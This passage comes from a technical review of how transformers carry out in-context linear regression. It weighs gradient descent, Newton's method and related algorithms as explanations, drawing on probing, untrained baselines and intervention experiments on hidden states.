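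The theorem shows that a transformer of moderate depth can implement Newton's method, but it does not describe the trained network. With 12 layers, the theorem's construction performs only four iterations, whereas the trained network's last layer matches the result of 21. The argument that rules out gradient descent at one step per layer therefore also rules out this version of Newton's method. To maintain that the trained network uses Newton's method, one would have to explain how a layer performs about three iterations or show that the network starts from a much better estimate.

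Fu and colleagues also offer as evidence that the transformer's induced weight vector lies close to the span of the example inputs, as Newton's method requires. But gradient descent from zero and conjugate gradient also stay in that span, so this finding does not favour Newton's method over them.

### Linear attention compared with faster Newton methods

Giannou and colleagues compared Newton's method with separately trained models of different depths, so they needed no new read-outs. The models had one to six layers of linear attention with four heads each and were trained on 50 examples in ten dimensions. The researchers varied one coordinate of the query and plotted the predictions. Within the training range, each model's predictions lay between those of ordinary Newton and the third-order version, which cubes the remaining error, when both ran for as many iterations as the model had layers.

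They explain this by comparing the powers of a matrix that each method can compute. If the input contains a symmetric matrix $A$, two layers of linear attention can produce powers up to $A^9$. Two ordinary Newton iterations reach $A^7$, and two third-order ones reach $A^{17}$.

This count overstates what the layers can do in regression, where the network receives examples and must first compute their covariance matrix. The fraction of the true weight that the model recovers is then a polynomial in the eigenvalue, of degree at most 1, 4, 13 and 40 for one to four layers. The same numbers of ordinary Newton iterations give degrees 4, 8, 16 and 32. Models with up to three layers therefore cannot exactly reproduce the same number of Newton iterations. They can still have lower error, because Newton's method starts slowly and training can find better coefficients.

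Outside the training range, the predictions were no longer linear in the query, so the models were not running any of these algorithms on such inputs. This may be partly because the models had no attention mask. Without one, the query token contributes to the keys and values as if it were another example, so a very large query could distort the computation. Giannou and colleagues also saw little improvement beyond four layers, which they attribute to training difficulties.

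### From an algorithm to a convergence rate

In October 2023, the title of Fu and colleagues' paper said that transformers learn higher-order optimization methods. They later changed it to *Transformers Learn to Achieve Second-Order Convergence Rates for In-Context Linear Regression*. The new title is easier to defend because the experiments measure convergence directly but identify the algorithm only by comparison with a few candidates. Fu and colleagues also acknowledge in a footnote to the revised paper that a variant of gradient descent can achieve such rates.

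The authors still argue that the transformer uses second-order information, meaning the curvature of the loss. They base this on their measurements and on known lower bounds on the number of steps that gradient-based methods need. But the classical bounds apply to problems with many more dimensions than steps. In 20 dimensions, conjugate gradient, which uses only gradients, reaches the exact solution after 20 steps. The bounds therefore give limited support to a claim about 12 layers, although the network clearly does better than one plain gradient step per layer.

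Work from 2026 adds other candidates but does not settle the question. One is the direct solution in *In-context learning of closed form solution to simple linear regression task*, which uses LayerNorm to perform the key division, although one of the paper's trained models may not divide this way. The paper leaves a detailed comparison with gradient descent to future work and notes that its networks may be too shallow for enough gradient steps, so it does not test whether a direct solution would replace an iterative one in a 12-layer model.

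*Transformers Efficiently Perform In-Context Logistic Regression via Normalized Gradient Descent* (2026) studies classification rather than linear regression. It trains a single layer to reproduce the output of gradient descent, and proves that the layer instead learns normalized gradient descent, a variant that rescales the gradient. A model trained to imitate one algorithm can therefore learn another that suits its architecture better. Fu and colleagues did not train their transformers to imitate Newton's method, so a close match with that method is even weaker grounds for assuming that the transformers use it.

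### Why the one-layer results still hold

A single linear attention layer takes one gradient step because it can compute little else. Fu and colleagues' 12-layer model, with softmax attention and feed-forward networks, could learn a much wider range of algorithms. Their results contradict the claim that each layer of such a model takes one plain gradient step, but they don't contradict the weight comparisons for a single linear layer.

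The two sets of results agree at layer 3, where the deep model first makes useful predictions. Of the methods in the table, the first step of conjugate gradient matches this layer best, and that step is one gradient step with a length chosen for the current examples. Faster progress begins after layer 3, as it did in von Oswald and colleagues' linear stacks once they had more than one layer.

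## Reading and altering the hidden states

Algorithms that give the same predictions can compute different intermediate quantities. Plain gradient descent turns the example labels into residuals and leaves the inputs unchanged, while Newton's method builds up an approximate inverse matrix from the inputs. Finding such a quantity in a transformer's hidden states, the vectors that each layer passes to the next, would be evidence of how the transformer computes its predictions. The usual tool is a probe, a small model trained to recover a chosen quantity from the hidden states while the transformer's weights stay fixed. The read-outs that Fu and colleagues trained for every layer were probes for the prediction.

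### Probes for the moment vector and the weights

Akyürek and colleagues probed a transformer trained on four-dimensional problems for two targets, the OLS weight vector and the moment vector $X^\top y$, which is the sum of the example inputs, each multiplied by its label. They trained a separate probe for each combination of target, layer and number of examples. Each probe averages the hidden states over the positions in the sequence, using learned weights that are the same for all sequences. It then applies either a linear map or a two-layer network with 512 hidden units.

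Probes could read the moment vector from around layer 7 and the OLS weights from around layer 12. Two-layer probes recovered both more accurately than linear probes. With up to four examples, the probes read mainly from the token of the latest label, which is the first token with access to all the examples so far. With more examples, they read evenly from the label tokens after the fourth. This makes sense for the weights, because four noiseless examples determine them, so every later label token can hold the same answer.

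These probes could hardly succeed by solving the regression problem themselves from the raw tokens. With two one-dimensional examples whose inputs are 1 and −1, the labels are 1 and −1 if the true weight is 1, and −1 and 1 if it is −1. The inputs and the labels both average to zero in either case, but the moment vector is 2 in the first and −2 in the second. A probe that starts by averaging the tokens equally therefore cannot tell the two cases apart. The network has to multiply inputs by labels first, and the probes did in fact do badly on the input layer.

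### Which algorithms the probes can separate

Gradient descent, ridge regression and Newton's method all use the moment vector. The first gradient step from zero is a multiple of it, and the other two methods multiply it by a matrix. If a transformer uses any of these methods to reach the OLS solution, its hidden states should therefore contain the moment vector first and the OLS weights later. Finding the moment vector is some evidence against methods that correct the weights after each example using the latest error, because those methods never form it.

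The delay between layers 7 and 12 is also hard to interpret because the two targets, the moment vector and the true weights, are correlated. For $N$ Gaussian examples in $d$ dimensions, the squared correlation between corresponding components is $N/(N+d+1)$. In four dimensions this is 0.44 with four examples and 0.89 with 40. On the longest sequences, a probe could therefore recover at least 89% of the variance of the weights from a layer that held only the moment vector, so the delay is informative mainly on short sequences.

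The way the trained network encodes the weights could be evidence for one algorithm over another. In Akyürek and colleagues' gradient descent construction, the weight vector sits in a token as ordinary entries, which a linear probe could read. In the trained network, however, two-layer probes recover the weights better than linear probes do. The network may store the weights in a nonlinear form, or the two-layer probe may finish the computation itself. In four dimensions, $X^\top X$ has only ten distinct entries, and a probe with 512 hidden units could learn to approximate the OLS weights from these and the moment vector.

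Other targets would separate the candidates better. The known constructions treat the example tokens differently:

| Construction | Labels in the example tokens | Inputs in the example tokens |
|---|---|---|
| Plain gradient descent | Become residuals | Stay the same |
| GD++ | Become residuals | Change at every layer to even out the eigenvalues |
| Newton's method | Stay the same until the inverse is ready | Stay the same, next to a copy multiplied by the approximate inverse |

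A probe for residuals would help distinguish gradient descent from Newton's method, and a probe for transformed inputs would help distinguish plain gradient descent from the other two. Akyürek and colleagues reported neither, and they call their probing evidence preliminary.

### Copying inputs and labels into one token

Before any of these algorithms can start, the network has to combine each input with its label. Von Oswald and colleagues trained a two-layer network on inputs and labels given as separate tokens, and its first layer seems to copy each label into the token of its input. The evidence comes from derivatives rather than a probe. Shortly before the error fell during training, the first layer's output became sensitive to the next token but not to the others.

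The timing supports this reading, but a derivative shows only that information moves between two tokens, not what the information is or whether the second layer uses it. An experimenter could test this by blocking attention between neighbouring tokens in the trained first layer and checking whether the error rises to that of a model without access to the pairs.

Even if copying is confirmed, it is weak evidence for any particular algorithm, because OLS, Newton's method and nearest-neighbour averaging also require each input to be paired with its label. The evidence for a gradient step in this network is that the error matched that of one step, and that one attention layer can do little else once another has joined the input and label tokens.

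### Probes in models of sequences

In a later paper from the same line of work, *Uncovering mesa-optimization algorithms in Transformers*, von Oswald, Schlegel and colleagues (2023) trained transformers to predict the next vector in synthetic sequences. In the simplest case, each sequence has its own hidden matrix, which turns each vector into the next one. Predicting the next vector is then a linear regression problem whose examples are pairs of neighbouring vectors, with the first vector in each pair as the input and the second as the label.

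If the models solve this problem by regression, an early layer should join each vector to the one before it. The researchers tested this with linear probes on models that had seven softmax attention layers, feed-forward networks and LayerNorm. A probe could recover the vector at position 49 almost perfectly from the first layer's output at position 50. The error rose quickly for vectors further back.

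The researchers then trained models on sequences that showed only part of the underlying state. One vector no longer determines the next, so a good predictor has to combine several. The first layer adapted, and the probes could now recover the vectors at positions 46 to 49. This is better evidence than copying alone, because the amount copied changed with what the regression problem required. But it still concerns how the network sets up the problem, which any regression method could then solve.

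For the solution itself, the paper starts from a difficulty with masked attention, which lets each token attend only to itself and earlier tokens. Stacking one-step layers under a mask does not give several steps of ordinary gradient descent. In the two examples used throughout, with inputs $(1,0)$ and $(1,1)$ and labels 2 and 1, one unmasked step of size 1 leaves the first example a residual of 0.5. With a mask, the residual is 1 because the first token cannot attend to the second example. Each token then subtracts the prediction of a different weight vector, so the next layer does not compute the gradient at any single weight vector. Von Oswald and colleagues expect the resulting algorithm to be slower than gradient descent. The GPT-2-type models of Garg and colleagues and of Fu and colleagues also used a mask, which is another reason not to expect each of their layers to perform one plain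 gradient step.

The paper proposes another route. Several layers first transform the current input into an approximation of

$$(X^\top X+\lambda I)^{-1}x_{\text{query}},$$

where the rows of $X$ are the earlier inputs, and a last layer takes one gradient step with the transformed input in place of the original. The paper also reports probes for these transformed inputs, which became more accurate from layer to layer. That counts against plain gradient descent, which has no use for such a quantity.

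Whether it counts in favour of gradient descent in a wider sense is partly a matter of naming. With a step size that cancels the factor $1/N$, one gradient step from zero on the transformed input gives

$$y^\top X\,(X^\top X+\lambda I)^{-1}x_{\text{query}},$$

and this is exactly the ridge regression prediction. Fu and colleagues' construction for Newton's method stores products of the same kind, an approximate inverse multiplied by an input. A probe that finds them supports a class of methods that invert the matrix gradually, and GD++ and Newton's method both belong to it.

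The researchers also designed a "mesa-layer", an attention layer that solves the regularised least squares problem exactly. They suggest that it offers another way to verify their hypothesis, because if trained transformers optimise in this way, adding the layer should improve them. But an exact least squares layer should help on any task where least squares is close to the best predictor, whatever computation a standard transformer uses instead.

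*On Mesa-Optimization in Autoregressively Trained Transformers* (2024) proves that a one-layer linear transformer trained to predict the next element of a sequence converges to one step of gradient descent if the distribution of the first element meets a certain condition. That step recovers the true process behind the sequence only if the distribution meets a stronger condition, so training can produce a gradient step that does not solve the task.

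### What untrained networks score

A probe's accuracy or a similarity score means little without a baseline. As a control, Akyürek and colleagues trained a transformer on problems whose weight vector was always $(1,1,1,1)$. This model can solve those problems by adding up the query's coordinates, without using the examples. The researchers then gave it problems with random weight vectors and trained probes on its hidden states. These probes recovered the moment vector much less accurately than probes on the main model.

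The control shows that training on varied problems matters, but it may be too easy to beat. The control model did not need the labels to do its task, so it could learn to discard them, and the random labels it received during probing were unlike those in its training. A transformer with random, untrained weights would be a harder baseline because it would not have learned to discard anything.

*In-context Learning and Gradient Descent Revisited* shows how much such a baseline can change a conclusion. Its cosine scores test a claim by Dai and colleagues that examples in a prompt change a language model's hidden states much as fine-tuning does. The model has 1.3 billion parameters, and the scores cover both the outputs of the attention layers and the attention maps. One baseline is completely untrained. Another keeps the trained embeddings and normalisation layers and randomises the rest. Averaged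 over the five tasks with baseline results, the scores are as follows:

| Model | Change in attention outputs | Change in attention maps |
|---|---|---|
| Trained | 0.09 | 0.22 |
| Trained embeddings only | 0.12 | 0.10 |
| Untrained | 0.09 | 0.15 |

The trained model does no better than the untrained one on attention outputs. It does better on average on attention maps, mostly because of one task, where it scores 0.31 and the untrained model scores 0.05.

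The paper also found that Dai and colleagues' original measure inflated the similarity by scaling each output to unit length before computing the changes. For example, let $z$ be the output without examples, and suppose the prompt and the fine-tuning add unrelated random vectors $r$ and $r'$, each with three times the squared length of $z$. Both new outputs are about twice as long as $z$, so after scaling, the changes are proportional to $r-z$ and $r'-z$. Both contain $-z$, so their cosine is about 1/4, although the actual changes, $r$ and $r'$, are unrelated. The trained model's average score over six tasks was only 0.19 under this measure, and it fell to 0.10 without the scaling.

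These results do not count against the regression experiments. Dai and colleagues' claim concerns gradients of the whole language model, in which the update to one layer depends on all the later layers, and a forward pass has not yet reached those when it computes that layer's output. When the paper replaced fine-tuning with a variant that updates each layer without using later ones, the average similarity rose from 0.10 to 0.17 for attention outputs and from 0.27 to 0.34 for attention maps, but both remained low. In the regression experiments, the gradient belongs to a small linear model and has a simple formula that an attention layer can compute. Those experiments also need an untrained baseline.

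### Changing the weight estimate

A model may not use a quantity in its prediction even if a probe can read that quantity perfectly. Joshi, Mueller and colleagues (2026) write in *Position* that, in research on language models, a probe establishes only an association, and that establishing an effect requires changing the hidden states and observing the output. They add that any set of tests leaves a class of explanations that those tests cannot tell apart.

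Kantamneni, Liu and Tegmark (2024), in *How Do Transformers "Do" Physics?*, intervened on transformers trained on noiseless linear regression with a single input, $y=wx$. They trained 25 models with one to five layers and hidden sizes from 2 to 32. Probes could recover $w$ from the larger models, often with a linear map, but frequently not from the smaller ones. A model can solve the task without computing $w$. After one example, it can compute $y_1/x_1$, which is $w$, and multiply it by the new input $x_2$. It can also avoid computing $w$ by multiplying $x_2/x_1$ by $y_1$.

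To test whether the models use $w$, they reversed the probe by fitting a map from $w$ and $w^2$ to the hidden states. They then used the map to change those states as if $w$ were 0.5 in every sequence. If a model uses this representation, its output divided by the input should then be 0.5. This worked in 4 of the 25 models, worked partly in 5 and failed in 16. In models that represented $w$ through its square, the outputs corresponded to both 0.5 and −0.5, as expected, since both have the same square.

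The four successful cases are strong evidence that an estimate of $w$ determines the prediction. The failures are harder to interpret, because the model may not use $w$, it may keep a second copy that the edit missed, or the edit may have produced hidden states that later layers cannot handle. Kantamneni and colleagues state their criterion as "if and only if", but a failed edit is weaker evidence that the model does not use $w$ than that wording implies.

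The successes do not show which algorithm the transformer uses either, because gradient descent, OLS and Newton's method all estimate $w$ and multiply the estimate by the query. With one input dimension, there is also only one eigenvalue, so their estimates differ only in size.

### An edit that separates gradient descent from Newton's method

To get evidence for one algorithm over another, an experimenter has to change something that both use, at a point where one would have used it more than the other. The information about the labels is a good choice because gradient descent compares its estimate with the labels at every step, while Newton's method, in Fu and colleagues' construction, first builds the approximate inverse from the inputs alone and applies it to the labels at the end.

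Suppose again that the eigenvalues are 1 and 0.1 and that $\eta=a=1$. After six steps, both methods give almost the same estimate, recovering all of the true weight in the strong direction and 47% of it in the weak one. Partway through, the experimenter changes the stored labels as if the true weight vector had increased by $\delta$. This means adding $\delta^\top x_i$ to each example's label entry if the network keeps residuals, or $X^\top X\delta$ to the moment vector if it keeps that instead. Gradient descent has only the remaining $m$ steps to fit the change, so it recovers the fraction $1-(1-\eta s)^m$ of $\delta$. Newton's method recovers the same fraction of $\delta$ in each direction as it would have of the original weights. The table gives the fraction of $\delta$ that reaches the final weight estimate.

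| Time of the edit | Gradient descent, weak direction | Newton's method, weak direction | Either method, strong direction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before the first step | 0.47 | 0.47 | 1 |
| After three steps | 0.27 | 0.47 | 1 |
| After five steps | 0.10 | 0.47 | 1 |

To check the edit, the experimenter can choose $\delta$ in the strong direction. If the prediction does not change by the full amount, the experimenter has probably not found where the network stores the labels, or the network runs neither algorithm in this form.

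A network could also run Newton's method by updating its weight estimate directly, through $w_{k+1} = 2w_k - M_kSw_k$. It would then need the labels only for the first estimate, so editing them before that point would have its full effect and editing them later would have none, whereas gradient descent predicts that the effect declines gradually with later edits. Conjugate gradient, like gradient descent, compares its estimate with the labels at every step, so distinguishing the two would require the exact sizes of the effects. The version of GD++ that transforms the inputs first and takes a single gradient step at the end would respond like Newton's method.

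The main practical obstacle is finding the labels in the hidden states, since Akyürek and colleagues' probes suggest that standard transformers encode the moment vector nonlinearly. An experimenter could avoid this by running the network twice on the same inputs, with labels from $w^*$ and then from $w^*+\delta$. They would then copy the hidden states of all the example tokens from the second run into the first after a chosen layer. If the query token accumulates the prediction, as in von Oswald and colleagues' construction, copying after three steps of gradient descent should transfer 0.20 of $\delta$ in the weak direction and none in the strong one. Under Newton's method, it should still transfer 0.47 in the weak direction and all of $\delta$ in the strong one. But a network could also run gradient descent with its weight estimate stored in the example tokens, and copying them would transfer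 as much as under Newton's method. A transfer that shrinks when the copying is done at later layers would therefore support gradient descent, but a constant transfer would not rule it out.
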